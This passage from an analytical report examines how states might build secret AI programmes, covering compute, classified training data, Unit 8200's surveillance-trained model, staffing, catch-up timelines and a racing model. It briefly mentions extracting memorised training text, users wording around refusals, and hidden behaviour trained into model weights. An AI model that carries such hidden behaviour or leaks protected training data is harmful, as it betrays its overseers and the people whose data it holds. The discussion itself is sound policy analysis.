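Chip factories are the tighter limit for China. The US and its allies keep China from buying the machines that print the smallest circuits, so its chipmakers have to pass each wafer through older machines several times. This ruins more chips and raises the cost of those that work. Even so, Chan writes that Chinese manufacturers aim to make five times as many advanced chips within one or two years. He concludes that the export controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but may speed up the Chinese chip industry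 in the longer term.

The controls probably hurt a secret state programme more than Chinese companies. Chan lists smuggled chips and computers rented abroad among the ways Chinese laboratories have kept close to American ones. A company can train a commercial model in a rented data centre in Malaysia, but an intelligence service would be very unlikely to send intercepted messages there. It would have to rely on chips inside China, where companies are competing for the same supply.

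The Chinese state owns a good deal of computing capacity. Local governments and the three state telecoms companies have built computing centres across the country, many of them under a national plan from 2022 that moves data centres to western provinces with cheap power. Reuters reported in July 2025 that some centres used only 20 to 30 per cent of their capacity, and that officials were planning a national network to sell the surplus. Many of the centres are small, far from their customers or full of chips that do not work well together. They could run a DeepSeek model for thousands of government offices, but developers would struggle to combine them for one large training run, because the chips in such a run have to exchange data constantly.

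Beijing has also been willing to accept weaker chips to rely less on foreign suppliers. In November 2025 Reuters reported that regulators had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and projects less than 30 per cent complete to remove any foreign chips already installed. State centres will therefore depend on domestic factories, while private companies may still get some better American chips.

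### Who could redirect computing power fastest?

A company could devote far more computing power to training a model than an agency could. Its managers can reassign chips from customers to a training team within days because the company already has the buildings, software and engineers. They need nobody's permission, though the company would lose revenue and probably some customers.

How quickly the American government could get more computing power would depend on how much secrecy it wanted. It could rent a large part of a commercial data centre within weeks, provided it had the money and a willing company. A fully accredited site would probably take a year or more to build. The government sets the accreditation rules, so in an emergency the president could relax them and have a modern commercial site disconnected from the internet and guarded. This would save most of the construction time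 but make spying easier for foreign agents, particularly if they had already compromised the building or its equipment.

China's leaders would face fewer legal obstacles than an American president. They can give orders directly to the state telecoms companies, and a 2010 law on national defence mobilisation allows the state to requisition civilian property once it has declared a mobilisation. China could probably commit a larger share of its computers sooner than the United States could. But if the two countries' shares of computing capacity are still roughly what they were in March 2025, a quarter of American capacity would exceed all of China's.

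## What do secret data and cleared staff add?

Secret data can make a model much better at a particular military or intelligence task, such as understanding a dialect or spotting a tank in drone video. There is little evidence that it makes a model more capable in general. To use the data, an agency also needs people who know how to train models and have security clearances. Few people meet both conditions, and American rules on pay and citizenship make them harder to hire.

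### Data that companies cannot buy

Intelligence services have recordings of phone calls and private messages. Armed forces and satellite agencies collect imagery, radar returns and sonar recordings, including some of foreign submarines and missiles that no company could get near. In wartime they also build up drone video and logs of which attacks worked. States with nuclear weapons hold measurements from nuclear tests. The United States carried out 1,054 of these tests before it stopped in 1992.

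Rivals don't all have the same data. Russia and Ukraine have by far the most recent records of large-scale fighting. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so the PLA has to rely more on exercises and simulations.

### How the data reaches a model

An agency can leave a model's weights unchanged and let the model look things up, using a technique known as retrieval-augmented generation. Software first cuts every document into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers chosen so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When an analyst asks a question, the software turns that into a vector too and scores each passage against it:

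similarity = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q is the question's vector and d is the passage's. The score is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the question and passage are unrelated. The software adds the best-scoring passages to the question, and the model answers from them. *These startups are racing to make AI safe* (German, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who asks how many American warships are in the Persian Gulf. The system fetches recent classified reports and passes them to a commercial model on secure servers. Such systems often erase the exchange afterwards, so the model retains nothing.

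Fine-tuning puts the data into the weights, so the model can use what it has learned without looking anything up. An agency could also include secret material in pre-training, but few secret archives hold enough usable text to make much difference among trillions of tokens.

The better method depends on whether the agency wants to give the model facts or a skill. In 2023 Oded Ovadia and colleagues at Microsoft tested a model with 7 billion weights on multiple-choice questions about news events that were not in its training data. It got 48 per cent right on its own, at most 59 per cent after fine-tuning on articles about the events, and 88 per cent with retrieval. However, retrieval cannot help a model that cannot interpret what it retrieves. A model that cannot follow spoken Palestinian Arabic, for example, has to be trained on the dialect before it can make much use of a library of Palestinian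 phone calls.

### Narrow gains and general ability

No agency has published a test comparing a model before and after training on secret data. The best measurements come from finance and medicine, where developers have also trained models on specialist archives.

Bloomberg, the financial data company, trained a model with 50 billion weights in 2023, taking about half of the training text from financial sources. The model beat open models of similar size at financial tasks. Later that year, researchers at Queen's University in Canada and J.P. Morgan found that OpenAI's GPT-4, which had no special financial training, beat Bloomberg's model on most of the tasks they compared. On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 got about 76 per cent right and Bloomberg's model 43 per cent. GPT-4 probably took around a hundred times as much computation to train, and this large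 advantage outweighed Bloomberg's large advantage in financial data.

The medical results are even less encouraging. Daniel Jeong and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. On medical questions, the medical version did better in 12 per cent of the comparisons, did worse in 38 per cent and tied in the rest.

These results probably understate what secret data can do. General models have already been trained on many medical papers and company reports, so the extra training adds little, but they have been trained on almost no intercepted phone calls. The US Army has seen some benefit from adapting small open-weight models to its own vocabulary. Each generation of TRACLM, a series produced by its analysis centre, did better at Army tasks than the one before. But learning Army jargon or a submarine's sound, even perfectly,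 doesn't make a model better at mathematics or writing software.

Several start-ups are trying to build specialist military models. Andrew Markoff, a former Marine whose company, Smack Technologies, raised $32 million, argues that general models can't work out which weapons must be where at what second. "There is no training set for World War Three," he says in Defense One's *Meet the startups trying to build military-specific AI*. His company relies on experienced operators to supply what the manuals leave out. Sherman Williams, who invests in such firms, concedes that none of them will beat the big developers on reasoning tests. He would still choose a model that is "85% as capable" but runs at the front over a better one in a data centre that soldiers cannot reach. Both men have a financial interest in these arguments, and no test supports the 85% figure, which Williams uses as an illustration.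 His argument is also more about where a model runs than about what it has learned.

A product described as military has not necessarily been trained on military data. The Pentagon calls ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government military-specific, but it announced no such training, and the features that MeriTalk's *DOD Rolls Out Secure Commercial AI Capabilities on GenAI.Mil* describes are mostly those of an office assistant.

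### Unit 8200's language model

Israel's Unit 8200 is the best-documented case of a spy agency training a large language model on its own secret data. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, a joint investigation with the Guardian and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, draws on three unnamed Israeli security sources and a 2024 public lecture by Chaked Roger Joseph Sayedoff. Sayedoff, an intelligence officer, presented himself as the project's leader, and a public account from a named officer is unusually good evidence for a programme of this kind.

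The army set up a team to study generative AI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. According to Sayedoff, the team hoped that AI agents would read all Israeli intelligence every five minutes and predict the next attacker. It made little progress at first. OpenAI refused to let the unit install its model on an internal, offline system. Existing models also handled the standard Arabic of newspapers and official speech but not the dialects people speak at home. The internet has few transcripts of private conversations that developers could use to train models on those dialects.

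The unit did have such conversations in the calls and messages it intercepted, which were mainly in Palestinian Arabic but also in Lebanese dialects, as The Jerusalem Post notes. Ordinary talk was as useful for training as anything suspicious. One source explained that a call telling someone to come outside because a friend is waiting by the school has no intelligence value but is "gold" for training. The unit therefore trained the model on the private conversations of many people whom nobody suspected of a crime. Zach Campbell of Human Rights Watch objected that the model could later help cast suspicion on people like them.

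One source put the training data at 100 billion words. If that comes to about 150 billion tokens, it is 1 per cent of the 15 trillion in the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model. Nobody has disclosed how large Unit 8200's model is, or whether the unit started from another developer's weights. Suppose that it trained a model with 7 billion weights from scratch:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (1.5 × 10¹¹) ≈ 6.3 × 10²¹ operations

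Sixteen AI chips could do this in about 11 days. An army can easily afford that much hardware, but the unit lacked people who knew how to build language models.

The unit gained those people when Israel called up its reservists for the war in Gaza in October 2023. Employees of large technology companies joined with knowledge that, in one source's words, had been "accessible only to a very exclusive group of companies worldwide". Ori Goshen, who co-founded the Israeli language-model company AI21 Labs, confirmed that some of his staff worked on the project during their reserve duty. Google said that its employees' reserve service had no connection with the company. Meta and Microsoft declined to comment.

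Unit 8200 was still training the model in the second half of 2024, and it was unclear whether the army had used it yet. The sources said its main purpose was to answer questions about particular people. An officer could ask whether two people had ever met instead of searching several databases by hand. One intelligence source said that tools like this also made it possible to track human rights activists and Palestinian construction in the West Bank.

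Much of the criticism of the model concerns faults that all language models share. Goshen warned that they sometimes produce answers that make no sense, and Campbell called them "guessing machines" that users tend to trust too much. Nobody outside the unit has measured this model's errors. The 10 per cent error rate sometimes mentioned in discussions of it is for Lavender, an older Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants.

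Intelligence sources worried more about scale than accuracy. The unit already had smaller models that translated calls into Hebrew and flagged people who expressed anger at the occupation, and the sources said these had greatly increased arrests in the West Bank. People there can be held for six months without charge on a vague suspicion, so even an accurate model could add to the harm by giving commanders more people to arrest. The army would not answer specific questions, but said professionals oversee its use of technology through a "rigorous process" to make the intelligence as accurate as possible.

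### The Pentagon's plan to train on classified data

In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported, citing a US defence official, that the Pentagon was discussing secure sites where AI companies could train military versions of their models on classified data. Models on the Pentagon's secret networks could already read such data, as Claude did during operations in Iran, but were not trained on it.

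According to The Decoder's summary, an accredited data centre would hold both a copy of a company's model and the classified material. The Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and cleared company staff would see it only in rare cases. Before using anything secret, the Pentagon would test models trained on unclassified material such as commercial satellite images. If the gain were small, it could drop the idea without exposing any secrets.

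The official's account does not specify who would control the finished model. If the company's contract still governed what the model could do, the Pentagon would have put its secrets into a product it could not freely use. The first companies would probably be OpenAI and xAI, according to Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models*. Reporting on the plan relied on only one unnamed source, and the department has not since announced training a model this way.

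### A model that knows too much

People with clearances may see only the secrets they need for their work. An analyst who studies Iraq should not read reports from agents in China, even if both sets of reports are top secret. A model trained on all of them does not keep them separate in its weights, so a user could get answers drawn from reports they are not cleared to read. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, raised this danger about the Pentagon's plan. He thought a leak to the public was unlikely because the models would stay inside the military, and he saw a greater risk in the whole department sharing one model.

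Language models can reproduce text from their training data. In 2020 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues recovered hundreds of exact passages from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by sampling large amounts of its output. The passages included names, phone numbers and email addresses, and some had appeared in only one document. A developer can train a model to refuse certain questions, but users regularly find wording that gets around the refusals.

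Emily Harding, a former CIA analyst now at a Washington think tank, calls training a model on secret material "kind of a Catch-22", because a model that has trained on enough of it to do its job "knows too much".

Retrieval largely avoids this. The software checks which documents a user is cleared to see and searches only those. If the Iraq analyst asks about agents in China, the model will find nothing because she isn't cleared to see those documents. Most of the people who make this case in German's article sell retrieval systems, but the reasoning is sound as long as the documents are labelled correctly. Retrieval works less well at protecting secrets that emerge only when someone combines several harmless facts. A model that searches quickly through thousands of reports could combine them by accident.

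An agency could train a separate model for each group of users, but the number of groups grows quickly with the number of compartments. Ten compartments of secret information give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 combinations of access. It would be more practical to train a small set of additional weights for each compartment and load only those a user is entitled to. The model would then be weakest on questions that span several compartments, which are often the ones intelligence chiefs most want answered.

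Training also makes it harder to delete data. American rules generally require the NSA to destroy unreviewed intercepts after five years if they were collected under Section 702, its main power to monitor foreigners' communications through American companies. Staff can delete an intercept from a retrieval library in seconds, but the only reliable way to remove what a model has learned from it is to train the model again without it.

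### Battlefield data from Ukraine

Ukraine has found it can trade its war records for support. In January 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then defence minister, called them one of the country's "cards" in dealing with other nations (The Decoder, *Four years of war, millions of hours of drone footage*). On 12 March he said allies could use a new platform to train drone software on millions of labelled images from tens of thousands of combat flights (The Straits Times, *Ukraine opens battlefield data access to allies’ AI models*). Ukraine promised German partners data in April. In August it made Britain the first foreign partner to get access to the platform itself, Avengers AI Labs (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine to give Britain access to battlefield data to train AI*).

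The platform holds more than 5 million labelled frames, most of them from DELTA, the system Ukrainian commanders use to follow the battle. The Ukrainian defence ministry removes identifying details and delays the release to protect soldiers. British companies can train models inside a secure environment but cannot download the images, according to *Ukraine’s deadly AI training platform for drone tech opens to UK companies* (Livingstone, 2026). Ukraine can therefore share the data while keeping control of it, and still have something to offer in the next negotiation. Britain has invited up to a dozen companies to propose uses, particularly for drones that must work when the enemy jams radio or satellite navigation.

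Ukraine's defence ministry has said that systems trained on the data analyse more than 100,000 drone video feeds a month and help to identify about 70 per cent of enemy targets in real time. Judging their accuracy would also require the number of false alarms, since a system that labelled every vehicle a target would miss no real ones. The systems are also image-recognition models, which are useful in a war but no substitute for a frontier model.

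Tools built with battlefield data can be used far from a battlefield. Antoniuk reports that the first technology from the British partnership is meant to protect a defence site from "protestors and hostile actors trying to gain intelligence". British officials have suggested that it could later be used in prisons, airports and railways.

Russia has set up a similar service. According to Sputnik's *Russia Turns Battlefield Footage Into Fuel for Training Military AI* (2026), the Russian defence ministry said in October 2026 that drone developers could train military AI on processed video from Russian combat drones, and that more than 40 organisations had joined. The Russian state owns Sputnik, and no independent source has confirmed the number of users or the quality of the video. Russia had its own reasons to build the service, since it has collected the same kind of footage for as long as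 Ukraine has.

### Why secret archives are hard to use

Much military data is raw, and a developer cannot train a target-recognition model until people have labelled what is in the training pictures. *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage' to be used* (Hale, 2026) reports that the American company Enabled Intelligence plans to train models on 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war in Ukraine. At 25 frames a second, that is 45 billion frames, or about 9,000 for every one of Ukraine's 5 million labelled frames. Neighbouring frames look nearly the same, so people only have to choose and label the useful ones. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses American satellite imagery, announced in 2024 that it would spend about $700 million on labelling.

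Old records can be wrong as well as untidy. American scientists made roughly 10,000 films of their atmospheric nuclear tests, which then decayed in vaults around the country. When the physicist Greg Spriggs and his team at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory began scanning them, they found that some of the original measurements were off by 20 to 30 per cent, so a model trained on the published figures would have learned the errors.

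Secrecy makes this worse by scattering data across networks that do not connect. NSPM-11 gave defence and intelligence chiefs until 3 October 2026 to start joint exchanges of data and models that staff on several separate networks could use, which suggests the existing arrangements were poor. The Pentagon is also testing AI to decide how secret a document should be. In the memo launching the pilot, officials wrote of "dysfunction" caused by outdated procedures for classifying and declassifying information (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). If classification labels are unreliable, a retrieval system that depends on them will hide documents from people who need them and show other documents to people who should not see them.

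### Pay, clearances and citizenship

The ordinary American federal pay scale stops at a little under $200,000 a year. OpenAI's stock awards alone averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, The Wall Street Journal reported. Agencies can exceed the normal scale for some specialists, and NSPM-11 directs them to use these powers, but no government salary comes close to what a leading researcher can earn. In December 2025 the federal personnel office opened the US Tech Force to place about 1,000 technologists in agencies for two years, at salaries of around $150,000 to $200,000. The program could attract good engineers early in their careers, but probably few people who have led the training of a frontier model.

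New staff also have to wait for clearance. In late 2024 a top secret clearance took about eight months on average, excluding the slowest tenth of cases. Until they are cleared, researchers usually can't work with the data that attracted them to the job.

With few exceptions, only US citizens can hold an American security clearance. MacroPolo, a think tank, studied researchers with papers at a leading AI conference in 2022. It found that of the top researchers working in the United States, only 37 per cent had taken their first degree there, while 38 per cent had taken theirs in China. Some of those from abroad have since become citizens, so more than 37 per cent could probably apply. However, investigators also look at an applicant's foreign relatives, which can delay or block an application from someone with parents in China.

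Cleared staff often have worse tools too. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes an unnamed official who pays for Claude at home and estimates that they can do in 20 minutes what takes four hours on government systems. The official could not build AI agents on GenAI.mil or connect it to an inbox. This is only one person's estimate, but a researcher used to working with agents would notice the difference in the first week.

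### Borrowing experts

Agencies struggle to hire the best people, so they have tried to bring some in part-time. In June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives lieutenant colonels in its reserve, in a unit named Detachment 201. They were Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI and Bob McGrew, OpenAI's former research chief. Each was to serve about 120 hours a year, or roughly 12 working weeks for all four combined, which is enough time to advise generals but not to train a model. Critics pointed out that some of the officers' employers sell to the armed forces. The Army said the officers would stay out of work in which they had a conflict of interest.

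NSPM-11 calls for a broader "AI National Security Strategic Reserve" of outside experts who could help when needed. The White House told the personnel office to begin setting it up by 3 October 2026. The office must still work out the reserve's size, pay and clearances. Clearances matter most, because experts who start the process only when a crisis begins might not be cleared in time to help. The president also tells security agencies in the memorandum to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include help with vetting the companies' personnel. Vetting company researchers could give the government more trusted experts than hiring them would, since they could keep their salaries.

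Israel's advantage here is hard to copy. Most of its Jewish citizens do military service, and many graduates of Unit 8200 go on to work for technology companies while remaining in the reserves. When the war began, the unit could call up reservists who knew both language models and secret work, and have them work full time. The United States could not do the same without bringing back conscription.

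### Chinese limits on researchers

China loses less from a rule that only citizens may do secret work. A 2025 study by Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution found that, of about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers, more than half had never left China for study or work. The PLA could in principle draw on much of the country's best AI talent without raising questions of nationality.

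The authorities seem more worried about researchers leaving or talking. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States, fearing that travellers might reveal confidential information or that a foreign government might detain executives to gain leverage over China. The Information reported around the same time that DeepSeek was holding some employees' passports. Both reports relied on unnamed sources. They concern staff at private companies, so they are not evidence of a secret government project. The restrictions would make such a project easier to hide, though, because foreign analysts could no longer learn much from a researcher's absence from an American conference.

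## How fast could a secret programme move?

An agency that wants its own frontier model can install a company's finished model or train one from scratch. Past installations have taken from about a month to well over a year. Training from scratch with a tenth of a leading company's computing power would leave the agency roughly 15 months behind, and it would probably do better to download a free model.

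Delays matter because the best AI models keep improving. Epoch AI tracks their progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which estimates both how capable each model is and how hard each test is, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 15 points a year after April 2024, up from about 8 before. Its November 2026 dashboard, *Trends in AI*, gives a rate of 14 points a year since September 2024. At 15 points a year, a six-month delay would leave an agency 7.5 points further behind. Epoch AI describes a gap of 8 points as similar to the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

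### Taking over a company's model

OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Microsoft installed it in a sealed top-secret cloud in May 2024, but the government had not yet accredited it for real work, according to DefenseScoop's *Microsoft deploys GPT-4 large language model for Pentagon use* (2024). McKay's *Microsoft Deploys Secure, Air-Gapped GPT-4 AI Model for US Intelligence Agencies* reports that Microsoft spent 18 months on the project and overhauled an AI supercomputer in Iowa for it, so work must have started before GPT-4 was public. Approval came in early 2025, according to DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use*. By then agencies could use GPT-4o, a newer model that had been public for about eight months.

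In January 2026 a strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026) set a much shorter deadline, requiring the latest models to reach staff within 30 days of public release and making this a main criterion for buying models. Results so far are mixed. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 reached federal customers through an approved online service about a month after its public release in July, Defense One reported. ChatGPT took much longer to join GenAI.mil, although that platform is also unclassified. Officials said in December 2025 that it would join soon, and in June OpenAI still expected to launch in early July (Konkel and Kelley 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says*). It arrived on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker 2026) mentions months of security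 testing.

| Installation | Time since public release | Points behind, at 15 a year |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon's target | 30 days | About 1 |
| GPT-5.6 on an unclassified federal service | About 1 month | About 1 |
| GPT-4o in a top-secret cloud | About 8 months | 10 |
| GPT-4 in a top-secret cloud, for testing only | About 14 months | 17.5 |

GPT-4's delay really cost nearer 10 points, because the frontier moved more slowly at the time.

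Contracts, accreditation and hardware can each delay an installation. An agency that works on all three at once waits only for the slowest, but the delays add up if it takes them one after another. In May 2026 the NSA lacked both the chips and the contract it needed for the newest ChatGPT. Its lawyers also still had to finish a classified contract with Anthropic that would keep the company's model away from Americans' data. The White House wanted to use that contract as a template for other companies, according to officials cited in a report reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Hardware is probably the slowest of the three. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build. The spy agencies need far less than a gigawatt, but their buildings have to meet stricter rules.

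Replacing a model can also take months. The Pentagon's deadline for removing Claude passed on 2 September 2026. On 10 September the Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, according to Vincent. The work on Maven had moved months earlier. Much of the effort goes into changing the software and habits that have developed around a model. Lauren Kahn, the former Pentagon official, worried that staff would keep checking for Claude's typical mistakes while its replacement made different ones, Scientific American reported.

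An agency can also get a model before the public does, as the NSA did with Mythos. This put the NSA ahead of most of the world but not ahead of Anthropic, which could already have been training a better model.

### Downloading a published model

An agency can use an open-weight model without a contract with its developer. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four months on average and by 8 points on its index. Four months of progress at the usual yearly rate would be only about 5 points. The gap in points was probably larger because the leading companies had just made an unusually large jump, though any conversion between months and points is rough.

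The lag is longer in hacking, one of the abilities that intelligence agencies most want. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives four to seven months, down from six to ten in its earlier tests. AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It did about as well as a Claude model from February 2026 on short hacking tasks, and about as well as one from November 2025 on long simulated attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, also judged GLM-5.2 significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

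A four-month lag plus a month or two for installation would leave an agency about six months behind, a shorter delay than it had with GPT-4o. An American agency might still refuse to use a Chinese model, because a developer can train hidden behaviour into the weights and nobody has a reliable way to find it. The PLA has less reason to worry about this when it uses a Chinese model.

### Training from scratch

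A new model's quality depends on how much computing power goes into it and how efficiently the developer uses that power. Multiplying the two gives effective compute. A better method that reaches the same result with a third of the operations triples effective compute.

Epoch AI and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) both put the growth in computing power for the largest training runs at about five times a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times more efficient each year. Together these make the frontier's effective compute grow 15-fold a year. A programme with k times less effective compute than the frontier is behind by the time the frontier takes to grow by a factor of k:

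lag in years = ln k / ln 15

With ten times less computing power, the lag is ln 10 / ln 15 ≈ 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A programme cut off from outside advances for a year also misses a threefold gain in efficiency, which adds ln 3 / ln 15 ≈ 0.41 years, or about 5 months. The total lag is about 15 months, or 19 points on Epoch's index.

The calculation assumes that the programme already has its chips and buildings, and that it starts with the companies' best methods and people who can use them. It also assumes that the programme discovers nothing of its own during its year of isolation, and that its computing power grows fivefold a year, staying at a tenth of the frontier's. If its computing power did not grow, the programme would fall another ln 5 / ln 15 ≈ 0.59 years behind each year.

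A tenth is a plausible share for the American spy agencies, because their $9 billion request would buy at most a quarter of the largest company site and analysts would use much of that capacity. In China, Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Even with equally good methods, a Chinese programme that took over all of Horinger would be about a year behind a company training on all of Colossus 2.

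The rate of algorithmic progress is the least certain number here. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year, and *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from three to 60. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change some estimates almost tenfold. The table keeps growth in computing power at five times a year and varies the rate for algorithms.

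| Yearly gain from algorithms | Lag from a tenth of the compute | Lag from a year's isolation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 12.0 months | 3.6 months | 15.6 months |
| 3× | 10.2 months | 4.9 months | 15.1 months |
| 6× | 8.1 months | 6.3 months | 14.4 months |
| 10× | 7.1 months | 7.1 months | 14.1 months |
| 60× | 4.8 months | 8.6 months | 13.5 months |

Faster algorithmic progress hardly changes the total delay, because a tenfold shortage of chips then represents less time but a year of isolation sets the programme back further. The highest estimate, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is for catch-up progress, the rate at which the computing power needed to match an existing level of ability falls. An isolated programme could not count on that rate, because developers who catch up often learn from the leaders' papers and models.

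A more serious objection is that computing power and algorithms may not be separate. According to *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), many of the measured gains may result from growing scale, since some methods save little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. In the extreme case, where all the gains depend on scale, isolation would cause no delay, but a tenfold shortage of computing power would delay the programme by ln 10 / ln 5 ≈ 1.43 years, or about 17 months.

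A secret programme cannot make up for a lack of chips by training for longer. With a tenth of the chips, a three-month training run would take 30 months. Epoch AI calculates that runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile, because chips and methods improve so quickly that a developer does better to wait and start a shorter run later.

Training from scratch therefore makes sense only for an agency that wants something other than the best model, such as certainty about what went into the weights. An agency that mainly wants capability could start from published weights and use its chips to adapt them.

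### What secrecy costs and saves

A secret model is tested only by cleared staff, who may share the developers' assumptions, while a public model has millions of users who soon find its faults. The NSA had this problem with the Clipper chip in the 1990s. It had designed the chip's encryption in secret, with a built-in way for the government to listen to calls. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, tested a related device and found that a checksum of only 16 bits protected the government's access. A computer could find a working checksum among the 65,536 possible values by trial and error, typically in under an hour. A user could then keep the strong encryption while preventing the government from listening.

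Secrecy also keeps teams small, because each new member needs a clearance and a reason to know. A small team can try fewer ideas, and where teams can't share results, one may repeat an experiment that has already failed for another.

In return, a secret programme has no customers to serve. If a company uses half its chips to answer customers' questions, a secret programme with the same number of chips has twice as much computing power for research and training. By the same formula, that saves ln 2 / ln 15 ≈ 0.26 years, or about three months. The programme also reveals nothing to its rivals, whereas OpenAI's release of o1 helped DeepSeek to catch up within months.

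### AI that does AI research

AI could speed up AI research, and companies are already relying on it more. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, had recently been doubling roughly every month. This figure doesn't measure what the researchers discover, and the growth can't continue for long, since a year of monthly doublings would multiply usage by 4,096.

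Suppose an unreleased model doubled the pace of its owner's algorithmic progress, from a threefold gain each year to a ninefold one. After a year, the owner would have a threefold advantage over a developer without the model, worth about five months at today's pace. The owner would usually be a company, but an agency with early access could also use the model for research if it had enough chips to run many copies and test their ideas.

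The advantage would keep growing only if the process sustained itself. Researchers who model this use a number called r, the number of times software efficiency doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles. If AI did all the research on a fixed stock of chips, better software would let the same chips do more research. Each doubling of efficiency would then take less time than the last if r were above 1, and more time if r were below 1. Nobody has measured r reliably for frontier AI.

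The available evidence counts against a self-sustaining loop at present. A University of Chicago team, writing for Epoch AI, found that the largest algorithmic advances of the past needed large amounts of computing power to develop and test. If that remains true, a shortage of chips would soon slow automated research, especially in a small secret programme. In November 2026 Epoch AI gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the two highest on its index.

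The index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, according to Epoch AI, whereas a self-sustaining loop should make it curve upwards. But the index covers only models that outsiders can test, so a loop that had recently begun inside a company might not show up yet.

### Two hidden leads in cryptography

Intelligence agencies have been years ahead of the public before. At GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, James Ellis showed by early 1970 that two people could exchange secret messages without first sharing a key. His colleague Clifford Cocks found a practical method in 1973. Anyone can encrypt a message using the published product of two large primes, but decrypting it is believed to require the primes themselves. While looking for a flaw in the idea, another colleague, Malcolm Williamson, devised a way to agree on a key over an open line.

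Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published the general idea in 1976, and Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman found an equivalent of Cocks's method in 1977. GCHQ was about six years ahead on the idea and four on the method, but it made little use of either. The arithmetic was slow on the computers of the time, and secrecy kept outsiders from developing the work further. By the time GCHQ made its role public in 1997, others had built secure internet shopping on the same mathematics.

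The other lead lasted longer and was more useful. In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the American Data Encryption Standard. Don Coppersmith, one of its designers, revealed in 1994 that the team had known about differential cryptanalysis by 1974. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, then looks for differences between the results that turn up more often than they should, which reveal parts of the key. IBM made its cipher resistant to the attack and, after talks with the NSA, kept quiet about the reason, because the technique worked against many other ciphers. Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published it in 1990, some 16 years later. Meanwhile, the Japanese telecoms company NTT had introduced FEAL, a cipher that proved very weak against it.

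Both leads were ideas that a few people could work out without much equipment, at a time when secret agencies employed many of the best cryptographers. Most leading AI researchers now work for companies, and an idea for training frontier models is of little use until someone tests it on a large scale. A programme with a tenth of the computing power and year-old methods would also need an idea that increased efficiency 30-fold to draw level. If efficiency triples each year, that gain would take the whole field about three years.

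A smaller discovery could still matter if an agency applied it to a finished model. A better way to train a model to find security holes, for example, could stay hidden for as long as the agency used it carefully. The two cryptographic cases are public only because someone eventually disclosed them, so they are weak evidence of how many such leads agencies still have.

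## Why might racing states take more risks?

A state in a race may take more risks because careful testing takes time, which could let a rival win. Researchers study this trade-off with mathematical models of what rational competitors would do under stated assumptions. In nearly all of these models, hostility between rivals makes them less careful. Results conflict on whether a close race is more dangerous than a lopsided one, and whether rivals are safer when they know how far along the other is.

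### A race with one winner

The simplest model is in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each chooses how careful to be.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| c | A team's capability, which it cannot change during the race |
| µ | The highest possible capability; each team's c falls at random between 0 and µ |
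| s | The team's chosen level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety) |
| e | Enmity, from 0 (a team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster) |
| n | The number of teams |

A team with capability c and safety level s has a score of c − s, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score finishes first, and its AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 for winning safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e is the level of enmity between teams, and 0 after a disaster, whoever caused it.

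Suppose there are two teams, each knows both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. In equilibrium, neither team can do better by changing only its own safety level. If the leader wins with safety s, the laggard can expect (1 − e)s. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, and could then expect about s − Δ. The leader picks the highest level of safety at which overtaking is not worth the risk:

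s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ/e

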